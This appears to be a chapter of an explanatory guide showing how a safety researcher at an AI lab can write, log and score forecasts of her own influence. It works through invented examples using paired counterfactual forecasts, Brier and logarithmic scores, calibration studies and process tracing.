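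She should write the joining entry before she accepts, because people may grow more confident once they have committed themselves. *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) raises this possibility about lawyers preparing for trial. She lists all her reasons for taking the job, including the salary and the interesting colleagues, and gives each a rough weight. She also writes down what she expects to influence, who she thinks would have the post without her, and how soon the lab would find that person. Joe Carlsmith's public post about moving to Anthropic, which estimates the danger and describes his doubts about the company, does some of this.

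The entry also needs her standard for judging the year, because that standard may shift while she works there. When she joins, she would call the year a success if her test could stop a launch. Ten months later, she may be pleased that the launch managers know her name and ask for her slides. Each small change in her standard will probably feel like growing more realistic, and some of these changes will be more realistic, since she will have learned how the lab works. She can change the standard if she writes a new dated entry with her reasons, leaves the old one unchanged, and judges the year by both. The same applies to the conditions under which she would leave, which are easier to state before she has friends on the team.

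Someone who joined two years ago can't write this entry now, but she can write what she remembers of her reasons, date it today and label it as a memory. The delay doesn't affect the forecasts she makes from today onwards.

### From "I will improve the safety culture" to a forecast

The researcher's first draft of her expected influence is "I will improve the safety culture". She will never be able to mark that right or wrong. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the forecasting site Metaculus gives a test, which it credits to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, of whether a clairvoyant could say definitively how a forecast turned out. A clairvoyant who watched every meeting at the lab for a year still couldn't say whether the culture had improved, because the researcher hasn't said what she means by it.

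So she asks what she would see if it did improve. Perhaps more staff would report problems, a manager would delay a launch over a test result, or the lab would make her test a condition of launch. She chooses the last one because the test is the reason she is joining and a written rule is easy to look up. Her second draft is "The lab will make our biological-weapons test a condition of launch by the end of November 2027."

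That is much better, but people could still argue about what it means. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about when restaurants would regularly sell a dish of cultured meat for less than $100. By late 2021 nobody was sure what "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant" meant, and the parties had to bring in an arbiter. The researcher's draft has similar gaps. "Launch" might or might not include a release to a few selected customers, and a manager might be able to waive a "condition" on the day.

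She closes these gaps with resolution criteria, which are conditions set in advance for counting a forecast as right or wrong. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, lists "trivial pathways" among the ways a question can fail. In her case, the lab could require the test but release the model whatever the score. Her draft forecast would then come true without anyone being safer, so she adds that a bad score must block the release.

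Criteria can also be precise but miss the point. Another question in *Types of specification problems in forecasting* asked whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. It did, but the criteria required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came, so the question resolved as no. If the researcher counted only a publicly announced rule, her forecast could likewise resolve as no even though the lab had adopted the rule. Reviewers at Metaculus, following its *Question Approval Checklist*, check that a question's headline covers neither more nor less than its criteria. By that standard, she should stop calling this a forecast about safety culture, because it covers only one rule. If she cares about whether staff report problems, she needs a second forecast.

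### Two probabilities and a chain of steps

She now needs a paired forecast, which gives two probabilities for the same event, one if she acts and one if she does not. For the second, she imagines herself in the job, doing the work her manager assigns but never pushing for the rule. This is a narrower baseline than the next-best candidate for her post, who might have pushed for the rule too, so her contribution would probably be smaller measured against him.

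She should first estimate the lower number, the probability that the rule is adopted without her. If she starts by writing out how she will win the rule, the explanation effect could raise only her estimate of what happens when she acts, which would widen the gap between the two numbers. For the same reason, she should write down how the rule might come about without her. Her team lead already favours it, and (in this invented example) a rival lab adopted something similar over the summer. She puts the probability of adoption without her at 0.45.

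Then she writes out the steps by which she would bring the rule about. *Have an Unreasonably Specific Story About The Future* recommends this to people in AI safety, whose daily work is often far from their goals. The method is to start from the goal, work backwards to today's task, and check whether each step is realistic. One worked example is a job on the biological-risk evaluation team of an invented lab. Its biggest assumption is that the company has a reasonable chance of slowing down or adding safeguards because of what its evaluators find. Someone who doubts that has much less reason to take the job.

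The invented researcher's chain has four steps, each with a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened. She finishes the test in time (0.9). Her team lead takes the proposal to the launch committee (0.75). The committee accepts it as a binding rule, not just a recommendation (0.5). Staff write the rule into the launch procedure, and it survives until the deadline (0.8). Multiplying these gives a 0.27 chance that all four happen.

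Her steps make a difference only if the lab would not have adopted the rule anyway, and she puts the chance of that at 0.55. Her expected contribution is therefore 0.55 × 0.27, or about 0.15, which raises the probability of adoption from 0.45 to 0.60. This assumes that she never spoils a rule that would otherwise have passed, for instance by irritating the committee. If she had a 5 per cent chance of spoiling such a rule, her contribution would fall by about two percentage points.

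Working it out this way shows her how much the committee's decision matters. If she raises the committee's chance of accepting a binding rule from 0.5 to 0.8, her contribution goes from 0.15 to 0.24. She has been at the lab for four weeks and has never met the committee, so she knows least about that probability.

People also tend to overestimate their own chances of success. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked American lawyers with a case due for trial to name their minimum goal and the probability of achieving it or better, then learned the outcomes of 481 cases. The lawyers were generally overconfident, and those with more years in practice were no better calibrated. Some lawyers had to list reasons they might fail before giving a probability. This didn't help, although a similar exercise in Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *Reasons for Confidence* (1980) had made people's confidence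 in their answers to general-knowledge questions more realistic.

Even slight overconfidence badly distorts a paired forecast. If the rule's true chance when the researcher acts is 0.52, she has overestimated that chance by eight points, but her estimate of her own contribution is more than double the true figure of 0.07. She should still write down why she might fail, because it takes a minute and may help her understand the result, but she shouldn't expect it to correct the number.

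Her full entry, all of it invented, looks like this.

| Item | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Date | 30 November 2026, four weeks after starting |
| Event | The lab makes our biological-weapons test a condition of launch |
| Deadline | 23:59 Pacific time, 30 November 2027 |
| Counts as yes | On that date, the lab's written launch procedure bars release of any new version of its main model, to any customer, until our team has run the test and the score is below a limit that the lab set beforehand |
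| Counts as no | A recommendation, a pilot, a test after release, or a rule that one manager can waive |
| Where I will look | The launch procedure on the internal site. If I have left, the lab's public documents. If they don't settle it, I mark it "unresolved" and keep it in the list |
| State of the decision today | Nobody has put a proposal to the launch committee. My team lead favours one |
| If I don't push for it | 0.45. My team lead proposes it herself, or the lab copies its rival |
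| If I push for it | 0.60 |
| Expected contribution | 0.15 |
| My steps | Finish the test (0.9), team lead takes it to the committee (0.75), committee accepts a binding rule (0.5), rule goes into the procedure and stays there (0.8) |
| Why I might fail | The committee likes the test but wants to keep the power to waive it |
| Reviews | 31 May 2027 and 30 November 2027 |

An expected contribution of 0.15 means that over twenty attempts like this one, she would expect the lab to adopt about three more rules than it would have without her. A single attempt is harder to score because she will see only what happens after the choice she makes. The written steps still help a little. If the lab adopts the rule after a customer insists on it, and her proposal never reaches the committee, her forecast was on the right side but her account of how she would change the lab was wrong.

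### Logging every attempt

Suppose she makes twenty attempts in a year, all with the same odds, and wins twelve. Most employees would be proud of that record, and she could describe each win in a performance review. But on her own forecasts, the lab would have decided nine of the twenty her way if she had said nothing. If she had instead made sixty attempts, each with a one-in-five chance that the lab would agree with her anyway, she could have expected twelve wins by staying quiet.

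She can only do this arithmetic if she knows how many times she tried, so the log lists every attempt to influence a decision, including the failures. She can't rely on memory for the number. Walters and Fernbach also found that investors selectively forgot some of their trades. An employee's failures are even easier to forget than a bad trade, because many of them leave no record. For example, she raises a worry at the end of a meeting, somebody says it's a good point, and the meeting moves on.

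A log entry can be three or four lines, and she should write it the same day. It gives the decision, what she asked for, and what she thinks would happen if she kept quiet, with a rough probability. She adds the result once she knows it. In February, for example, she asks for two weeks to run the test before each release, but the managers had planned three days. She estimates a 10% chance of getting two weeks without asking. In March they settle on one week. She records that as a partial win, which is honest only if she decided beforehand what would count as one.

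She also has to decide what counts as an attempt, or she will log only the arguments she enjoyed. A workable rule is to log anything she says, writes or refuses to do in order to change a decision. This includes helping a launch happen sooner, such as by fixing a fault that was holding up a release. That influence is as real as her influence on safety rules, and a log of safety arguments alone would leave it out.

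It is useful for the person keeping the record to include some decisions that she cared about but did not contest. If the lab decides as she wanted in 40 per cent of the cases where she objects and 35 per cent of the cases where she doesn't, her objections may have little effect. The comparison is rough because it understates her influence if she saves her objections for the hardest cases, and overstates it if she saves them for the ones she expects to win.

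### Ways to cheat

The easiest way for the researcher to cheat is to describe the event vaguely. "The lab will take testing more seriously" comes true almost whatever the lab does, and Farnam Street warns that vague words leave the writer wiggle room. Before she finalizes a forecast, she can show a friend the event and the criteria without the probabilities, and describe a few possible outcomes, such as the lab adopting the rule but suspending it for one urgent release. If they disagree about whether the event happened in any of them, the criteria need more work.

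She might also forecast something that the lab has already decided. Suppose the launch committee agreed on the rule last week and her team lead mentioned it to her. A forecast of 0.95 would come true and look like skill, and pushing for the rule would look like influence. The paired format makes this harder, because an honest second number would also be about 0.95, leaving her no contribution to claim. The line on the state of the decision also helps, because she has to write down what she knows that day. If she later learns that the committee had decided before she wrote the forecast, she should add a dated note to the entry and stop claiming any contribution to that decision.

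The reviews are easy to skip. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues interviewed 859 lawyers at the start and completed follow-ups with 481. In 331 cases the trial was delayed past the end of the study, and a few lawyers could no longer remember which case they had chosen, even though they had given it a code name. An employee who reviews only when she feels like it will probably do so after good months. Labs postpone things too, which is one reason the researcher's criteria refer to a written procedure with a fixed deadline and not to the next launch. If the rule is still "under discussion" on 30 November 2027, the criteria have not been met.

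Drucker's interval of nine or 12 months suits the final review, and a check at six months lets her record a new probability while there is still time to act on it. She dates the new figure and writes it beside the old one. For reminders, *Will I Still Love Me Tomorrow?* (Patti, 2007) suggested FutureMe, a service for sending emails to oneself up to 50 years ahead. A reminder only has to say "review forecast 4", and it should leave out the forecast itself because employment contracts and the law limit what she can write down or take home.

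Editing old entries is the hardest form of cheating to notice, because she may believe she is only making them clearer. For example, she might change "will make the test a condition" to "will use the test in launch decisions" because she is sure that is what she meant. She should never alter an entry after the day she writes it, and should add any corrections underneath, with a date. She can write in ink in a bound notebook, or use software that keeps every earlier version.

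Leaving a copy with a friend outside the lab is stronger protection, because she can't change the friend's copy and the friend can ask about the review when it's due. If the contents are confidential, she can send the friend a hash of the file instead, which is a short string of characters that a program computes from it. A year later she can run the program again to show that the file hasn't changed, because changing even a comma would give a different string.

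Sending a friend a fingerprint of each forecast won't stop a researcher from writing ten contradictory forecasts and later showing only the one that came true. So she numbers her entries, and the friend keeps count. If the friend has ten fingerprints and she brings three forecasts to the review, the friend can ask to see the other seven scored.

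## Scoring forecasts of one's own influence

Once a deadline has passed, the researcher marks the forecast 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. One mark tells her very little, because an event she put at 0.6 should fail to happen four times in ten. To judge a whole list, she can use the Brier score, the average squared gap between her probabilities and the outcomes. A forecast of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always writes 0.5 scores 0.25, and lower is better. (The original version, from 1950, also counts the squared gap for the event not happening, which doubles every figure. Some researchers still use it, and their results appear below on the smaller scale.)

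### Why the gap is squared

Averaging the plain gaps between forecasts and outcomes would reward exaggeration, though it would be simpler. If the researcher believes an event has a 0.6 chance and writes 0.6, her expected gap is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.48. If she writes 1, it is only 0.4. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a weather forecaster earns whatever probability she gave to the weather that occurs. She believes the chance of sun is 70 per cent, cloud 20 and rain 10. On average, she earns 0.54 if she reports those probabilities and 0.70 if she claims to be certain of sun.

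Squaring removes the temptation. If she believes p and writes q, her expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Her forecast doesn't affect the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when q equals p. If she believes the probability is 0.6, writing 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.24 and writing 1 gives 0.40. Statisticians call a rule strictly proper if stating one's true probability is the only way to get the best expected score. Counting how often she was on the right side of 50 per cent is not strictly proper. As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out, that count treats all forecasts on the same side alike, so someone who believes 0.6 can write 0.99 and expect the same score.

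### The first ten forecasts

Suppose that by September 2027 ten of the researcher's smaller forecasts have come due, while the one about the launch rule has two months left. She pushed for all ten changes, so for each she scores the probability she gave for the case where she pushes. Everything in the table is invented.

| What she expected to bring about | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
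| Her team runs the test on every internal model | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Managers give the team two more engineers | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| The lab publishes the test results with its next model | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |
| An outside evaluator gets early access to a model | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| The launch committee reads the test report before it votes | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| The launch committee gives her team a seat | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
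| Managers delay one release until the test is finished | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| The launch committee extends the test to releases for selected customers | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| The launch committee requires written reasons for shortening a test | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |
| The lab promises to report bad scores to the government | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| **Average** | **0.63** | **0.40** | **0.229** |

Four of the ten events happened. Someone who had forecast 0.4 every time would have scored 0.24, slightly worse than she did. *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* measures such differences as a share of the baseline score, and hers is under 5 per cent. The baseline is demanding because nobody knew beforehand that the rate would be 0.4.

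Her score combines calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, about 70 per cent of the things she puts at 0.7 come true. Discrimination, which forecasters also call resolution, is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. A person who wrote 0.4 ten times here would have been perfectly calibrated but shown no discrimination.

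The researcher gave an average forecast of 0.75 to the events that happened and 0.55 to those that didn't, so she had some idea which changes were more likely. But she was too hopeful about nearly all of them. If she had lowered every forecast by 0.2, her score would have been 0.177.

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the formula that separates the two:

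Brier score = calibration − resolution + variability

To use it, she groups identical forecasts. The calibration term is the average squared gap between each group's probability and the share of its events that happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall rate, here 0.4. Variability depends only on the overall rate and is 0.4 × 0.6. Her score is 0.079 − 0.090 + 0.240 = 0.229. She shouldn't rely much on the first two terms, because four of her seven groups contain a single forecast. The share in such a group can only be 0 or 1, so a lone forecast of 0.5 always looks badly calibrated.

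### When one bad miss matters more

The best-known alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) lists both as strictly proper. Her ten forecasts score 0.649, against 0.673 for always writing 0.4. Lower is better, so her forecasts beat the constant one under this rule too.

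The logarithmic score penalizes a nearly certain but wrong forecast much more heavily than the Brier score does. If she had put the third event, publication of the results, at 0.99 instead of 0.8, her Brier score would have risen from 0.229 to 0.263, and her logarithmic score from 0.649 to 0.948. If she had put it at 1, her logarithmic score would be infinite, however good her later forecasts were.

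Most influence forecasts fall in the middle of the probability range, where the Brier score is easier to work with. The logarithmic score is better for rare disasters. If a serious accident happens, two people who gave it a 2 per cent and a 0.1 per cent chance get nearly equal Brier scores of 0.96 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 3.9 and 6.9.

### Could it be bad luck?

The researcher's ten probabilities add up to 6.3, so she expected about six successes, but she got four. To see how surprising that is, she adds up p(1 − p) for each forecast, which gives 2.01, and takes the square root. The result, 1.42, is the standard deviation, roughly how much the number of successes would vary by chance. Her shortfall of 2.3 is about 1.6 standard deviations. If all ten probabilities were right and the events were independent, she would get four or fewer successes about one time in ten.

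People often take a gap seriously once it reaches two standard deviations. If she kept falling short at the same rate, the gap would reach that size with about sixteen forecasts.

But that calculation assumes independent events, and the events she forecast all concern one lab. Four of her six failures needed the launch committee's agreement. If its chair dislikes binding rules, that one opinion caused all four failures, and she has learned one thing about the lab rather than four. A rival's surprise release could likewise defeat every proposal that takes extra time.

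Even a mild correlation of 0.2 between every pair of events would raise the standard deviation to about 2.4, so her shortfall would be only one standard deviation. More forecasts of the same kind wouldn't help much, because at that correlation the shortfall would never exceed about 1.2 standard deviations, however many she made. She learns more from forecasts about different managers and different kinds of decision, and from a second year in which the lab's circumstances have changed.

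### The number that never gets a score

With enough varied forecasts, she can learn whether she expected too much change at the lab, but she can't tell from the scores what caused the changes that occurred. The managers may have delayed the release because of her argument or because a customer wasn't ready, and she gets 0.16 for that forecast either way.

This also limits what she can learn from a paired forecast. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports the same difficulty with questions of the form "will North Korea test a bomb if the United Nations does this, and if it doesn't?" Forecasters gave a probability for each case, but only the case that came about could be scored. The researcher pushed for the launch rule, so she can score only her 0.60. If she had written 0.20 instead of 0.45 for the case in which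 she kept quiet, she would have claimed a much larger contribution and received the same Brier score.

Forecasting the uncontested decisions in her log as well gives her a partial check, because the scores show whether she tends to underestimate what the lab does without her. To find out whether she caused a particular change, she needs evidence about how the lab came to make it.

### What training and feedback achieve

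The best evidence that people can get better at forecasting comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research group run by Mellers, Philip Tetlock and others. From 2011, it competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of world events, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office by a certain date. Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned some of them to 45 minutes of training, which taught them to ask how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence.

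In the first year, volunteers who worked alone without training averaged 0.22 on forecasts made in a question's first week, and those with this training averaged 0.20. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, put the improvement over four years at 6 to 11 per cent. An improvement of that size would lower the researcher's score from 0.229 to between 0.20 and 0.22. The gain is small, but the training takes less than an hour.

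Working with others helped too, and the best forecasters did far better than the rest. Mellers and colleagues put the top 2 per cent from the first year in teams together. In the second year these "superforecasters" averaged about 0.13 in the first week of a question, against 0.23 for untrained volunteers working alone. They also revised their forecasts more often, making 7.8 predictions per question against 1.4 for solo forecasters. Since they were chosen because they were already good, we can't tell how much of their lead came from the extra work. Still, *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) found that time spent deliberating and frequent updating predicted accuracy, which is a reason to take the six-month review seriously.

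Experience alone improved calibration less. Moore and colleagues found that forecasters with three years in the tournament were about as well calibrated as those with one, although they had received regular scores throughout.

Studies disagree on whether feedback improves calibration. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (2023), 153 business students each made 52 forecasts about American college football, and less than half an hour of the more challenging training modestly improved their calibration and Brier scores. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, ran two larger experiments, in which 610 and 871 people judged which of two cities had the larger population. Some were told after each answer whether they were right, while others also received a score and were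 told whether they were over- or underconfident. Neither group became better calibrated. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI-augmented predictions*, report that help from a language model makes human forecasters more accurate, but how much the researcher could use one depends on how much her employer lets her tell it about internal decisions.

Training can also make calibration worse. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial course. The analysts became less overconfident when estimating ranges, but they had been underconfident on true-or-false questions and became more so. The course seems to have made them less confident in general, without making them better at knowing when they were right.

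Moore and colleagues measured overconfidence by taking the outcome each person thought most likely and comparing how sure they were with how often they were right. Untrained solo forecasters were 4.3 percentage points too sure, and training cut this to 2.0. The researcher was 69 per cent sure on average and right 65 per cent of the time, so by this measure she was no worse than the untrained volunteers. Her mistake was leaning towards yes. Being less confident in general would move her 0.3 forecast up towards 0.5, even though the event didn't happen. She should instead lower her forecasts of success. Part of the gap between those forecasts and the actual success rate may be luck, so a sensible first correction is half of it, about 0.1.

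### Papers, trials and grants

None of these training studies asked people to forecast the results of their own efforts. Other studies did, without training the forecasters, and found much larger errors. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, surveyed people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Many of these people do the same kind of work as staff at AI labs. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, asked lead investigators about trials they had just registered.

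| Forecast | Average probability | How often it happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| My paper will be accepted | 68% | 26% | 0.40 to 0.44 |
| My trial will get a positive main result | 60% | 43% | 0.25 |
| My trial will recruit enough patients | 79% | 43% | 0.38 |
| My trial will finish on time | 72% | 13% | 0.52 |

The paper authors' median forecast was 70 per cent, even though the question included the conference's recent acceptance rate of about 21 per cent. If they had all forecast 25 per cent, they would have scored about 0.19. Forecasts above 35 per cent had no relation to the results, so a paper whose author gave it a 90 per cent chance was no more likely to be accepted than one whose author gave it 40. Authors whom the conference had invited to review papers did somewhat better than the others, so seeing how decisions are made may help a little.

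The trial investigators were worst at forecasting recruitment and timing, which they could presumably influence more than whether the treatment worked. Only 16.7 per cent of those invited responded, and the others may have been more realistic, or less. But the errors are large, and all are in the same direction as the researcher's.

Grant-makers have done better. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) covers 743 forecasts by Open Philanthropy staff about their own grants, which had a Brier score of 0.217. The staff were reasonably well calibrated overall, though only slightly more than half of the eight events they put at 90 per cent or more happened. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 198 forecasts by researchers at the charity evaluator, who were slightly too optimistic about events they thought likely and often too optimistic about timelines. Grant-makers'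 errors may be milder because they mostly forecast what other people will do with the money.

An employee forecasting her own influence at a lab is probably closer to the paper authors, since she makes a proposal and a committee decides. The paper authors' mistake also shows that looking up the usual rate is not enough. She should first write the rate down, for instance that the committee accepted three of the last twelve proposals from non-members, and then give a reason for each adjustment away from 25 per cent.

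### Forecasts she can make come true

A strictly proper score rewards honest forecasts on the assumption that the forecaster can't affect the event. But an employee forecasting her own influence is trying to affect the event. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.3 that the lab will promise to report bad scores to the government. Her Brier score will then be better (lower) if the lab refuses, which adds 0.09 to her total, than if it makes the promise, which adds 0.49. If she cared mainly about her score, she would stop pushing for anything she had rated unlikely. She could do better still by forecasting 0.05 for ambitious changes and making no effort to achieve them.

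She might also fill the list with forecasts about things she controls. Suppose she adds five forecasts of 0.95 about her own tasks, such as sending a report by Friday, and does all five. Her average score improves from 0.229 to 0.154, although she knows no more about how the lab makes decisions. Open Philanthropy's forecasts included an 80 per cent chance that staff would want to renew a grant, which was partly up to the forecaster. GiveWell's researchers forecast the results of analyses they planned to do themselves, but some forecasts came due before anyone had done the work, so controlling an event doesn't guarantee that it will happen on time.

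The researcher should therefore list her forecasts about what the lab will decide separately from those about what she will do. Only the first list bears on her influence, though the second can show whether she plans realistically. Prieto warns that people who score their own forecasts may settle ambiguous cases in their own favour, perhaps without noticing. If the launch committee skims a summary of her test report before voting, she will be tempted to count that as reading the report. The friend who holds the copies can decide such cases, provided the researcher is allowed to tell the friend what happened.

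## Finding out what would have happened without you

One of the ten changes the researcher pushed for was delaying a release until her team had finished its test. Before sending the launch lead a memo asking for this, she estimated a 0.60 chance that the release would be delayed if she sent it and a 0.42 chance if she kept quiet. The managers postponed the release, but because she had sent the memo, she could score only the 0.60 estimate against what happened.

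She can still start from the 0.42. In a hundred situations like this one, she expected 60 delays with a memo and 42 without, so 18 of the 60 needed the memo. Now that the delay has happened, her first estimate of the chance that it depended on her is 18/60, or 0.30. This assumes that a memo never leads managers to drop a delay they would otherwise have chosen. The 0.30 is only as reliable as her guess about what would have happened that month if she had kept quiet, so she needs other evidence about that.

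### Asking the unscored question properly

A simulation makes it possible to score both halves of a paired forecast. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, wrote forecasting questions about Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete. They can copy a saved game, change one thing, such as giving a civilisation 500 extra gold, and run both versions forward, so that each has its own outcome to score forecasts against. They call this part a demonstration, and warn that skill at forecasting the game may not transfer to a world with adaptive, human-like opponents. IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, also tested counterfactual forecasting in simulations, because nobody can re-run history. The researcher could practise on such a game, but she can't score forecasts about her own lab this way, because she can't re-run the lab with one thing changed.

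She can at least check that her 0.42 is an estimate of the right thing. If she pictures a month in which she kept quiet, she may picture one in which she had no reason to speak, perhaps because the managers had already agreed to wait. Her estimate would then be too high. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, a company's account of its own forecasting product, shows how large this error can be. In its example, Claude Opus 5 put the chance of a billion-dollar disaster caused by AI at 62 per cent if the United States legislated a pause in frontier training before the end of 2026, and at 8 per cent if it didn't. The model's explanation was that only a severe shock would produce such a law, which it gave a 1.5 per cent chance, and that the same shock would probably do the damage. The 62 per cent was a reasonable forecast, but it wasn't an estimate of what a pause would cause.

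*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the same trap with mask mandates. Someone convinced that mandates save lives could still forecast more deaths in a country with a mandate, because governments impose mandates when many people are dying. Karger and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if the policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed as it is now. A researcher could likewise ask, "It's Monday and the memo is in my drafts folder. If I delete it, what is the chance of a delay?"

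FutureSearch lists four conditions under which the gap between two such forecasts is likely to reflect the decision's causal effect: a specific person is deciding, that person supplies the context, the decision is soon, and it is hard to undo. Sending a memo today meets all four, but leaving the lab some time next year does not, because the lab could change a great deal before then.

### Four tests for a piece of evidence

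Process tracing is a way to judge what caused a single event by asking how likely each piece of evidence would be under each rival explanation. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests that political scientists use for this. The tests differ in whether missing evidence rules out an explanation, and whether finding the evidence is enough to establish the explanation. The examples here are invented to fit the memo.

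| Test | Evidence | If she finds it | If it turns out to be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The launch lead had praised her work that month | The memo is slightly more likely to be the cause | Slightly less likely |
| Hoop | The managers knew about the memo before they postponed | The memo stays in the running | The memo wasn't the cause |
| Smoking gun | The launch lead wrote that morning that he had been going ahead until he read the memo | The memo was the cause | Somewhat less likely |
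| Doubly decisive | A full recording of the meeting, in which the managers drop a settled date because of the memo and for no other reason | The memo was the cause and the rival explanations are wrong | The memo wasn't the cause |

BetterEvaluation, a website for people who evaluate programmes, notes that doubly decisive evidence is rare in practice. Collier also warns against taking the categories rigidly, and in a 2019 addendum he recommends later work that treats them as matters of degree. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely it is if the memo was the cause than if it wasn't. In the hoop test, for example, there might be a 0.98 chance that the managers knew about the memo if it was the cause, and a 0.6 chance if it wasn't. Learning that they knew would then raise her probability that it was the cause only from 0.30 to 0.41, while learning that they didn't would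 lower it to 0.02.

Process tracing suits one person inside a lab because it works on a single event and uses evidence she may come across at work. However, she hears much more about her own part in the event than about other possible causes. For example, she knows every word of the memo but may not know that a customer had asked for a later date. She should therefore start by listing the other explanations, such as an unready customer, a fault in the model or a shortage of chips, and look as hard for evidence of each as for evidence of her own influence.

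*Predicting The Past* (2026) proposes that historians say in advance what they expect missing evidence to show if it becomes public, which makes their arguments easier to test. The researcher might expect to see the committee's minutes in the spring. She can write down now that if the memo caused the delay, the minutes should mention the test before a new date, and the delay should be about as long as the test needed. If the launch slipped by three weeks and the test needed four days, something else probably contributed to the delay.

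### Working through the delay

She starts from 0.30. The launch lead then tells staff about the postponement, and his message cites her memo. She puts the probability of such a message at 0.6 if the memo was the cause, since managers often announce a delay without explaining it. If it wasn't, she puts it at 0.1, since he might still mention a safety memo to make the lab look careful. Her new estimate is:

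(0.30 × 0.6) / (0.30 × 0.6 + 0.70 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72

A few days later she learns that a rival lab delayed its own launch in the same week. If her memo caused her lab's delay, the rival's delay is a coincidence, and she gives it a probability of 0.2. If something else caused her lab's delay, that cause might well have affected both labs, as a newly discovered way of attacking their models would, so she gives the rival's delay a probability of 0.5.

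(0.72 × 0.2) / (0.72 × 0.2 + 0.28 × 0.5) = 0.144 / 0.284 = 0.51

The rival's delay lowers her estimate because it is more likely under the other explanations, though it is still compatible with her memo having worked. She would have reached the same figure if she had learned the two facts in the opposite order.

The calculation treats the two pieces of evidence as independent under each explanation. If the launch lead had already heard the rival's news when he wrote, he might have cited the memo because "they're delaying, so we are too" would have sounded weak. His message would then be less informative than she assumed.

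She also has to count the memo as "the cause" only if the launch would have kept its date without it. If the managers were going to learn of the new attack the next morning and postpone because of it, the memo and the attack were each enough to delay the launch. She then has to record the case as "not the cause", however sincerely the launch lead thanked her. Collier's addendum makes the related point that rival explanations don't always exclude one another.

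The 0.51 probability also doesn't measure how much difference she made. *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, from a toolkit by the development research institute IIED, says the method can show how and why a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate the net effect. If the delay lasted three weeks, a 0.51 chance that it depended on her gives an expected effect of about a week and a half. That figure leaves out the cases in which the managers would have postponed by one week anyway and her memo extended the delay to three.

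### While she is away

When she goes on leave, she can check her forecast of what would happen without her. Suppose she takes four weeks off in July 2027, when three releases are due. Before leaving, she writes down a 0.5 chance that the managers will shorten the test on at least one of them, and a 0.2 chance that they would do so if she stayed. When she comes back, she can score the 0.5 forecast against what happened.

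Suppose her colleagues shortened the test on two of the three releases during her leave, and on only one of the six before it. This is weak evidence that she protects the test, because if the three shortenings had fallen at random among the nine releases, at least two would have landed in her leave 23 per cent of the time. She needs data from several absences, her own or her colleagues', before the pattern means much.

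A short, planned leave can make an employee seem to matter less than she does, because colleagues follow the checklist she left and put off difficult decisions until she is back. A sudden illness can make her seem to matter more, because nobody has had time to learn her job. Both absences show how the lab does when colleagues cover her work, but the replaceability claim is about how it would do if the next-best candidate had her job.

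A transfer comes closer to showing what she wants to know, because the lab usually appoints a successor. She can write down what she expects her old team to do in the six months after she moves, then check whether it did. The successor will have her notes and can still send her questions, so the comparison will understate what the team would have lacked if she had never worked there. Economists have studied the same kind of event in much larger samples of workers who died or left their jobs.

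She can run a smaller, quicker test of what would happen without her by refusing a task. Suppose a manager asks her to write code that would let a release go out sooner. She records that she could finish it in six days, then declines. If a colleague does it in nine, her refusal delayed the code by three days and took him away from whatever he had to drop. If he finishes in five, she learns that somebody else would have done this task, and faster. But a lab can cover one task from its existing staff far more easily than it can fill a post, so a quick replacement here is only weak evidence that the lab would fill her post as quickly. If she refuses often, managers will also stop offering her such work, and she will no longer see who does it.

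### Labs that didn't have her

She can also check whether other labs made the same change without her. Suppose her lab adopts the launch rule by the November deadline, and two of five comparable labs adopt a similar one in the same year. That rate is close to the 0.45 probability she gave for adoption if she said nothing, which is mildly reassuring. If four of the five had adopted it, her estimate of her own contribution would look too high. She can gather this evidence from published policies, so it doesn't depend on colleagues' memories or their opinion of her.

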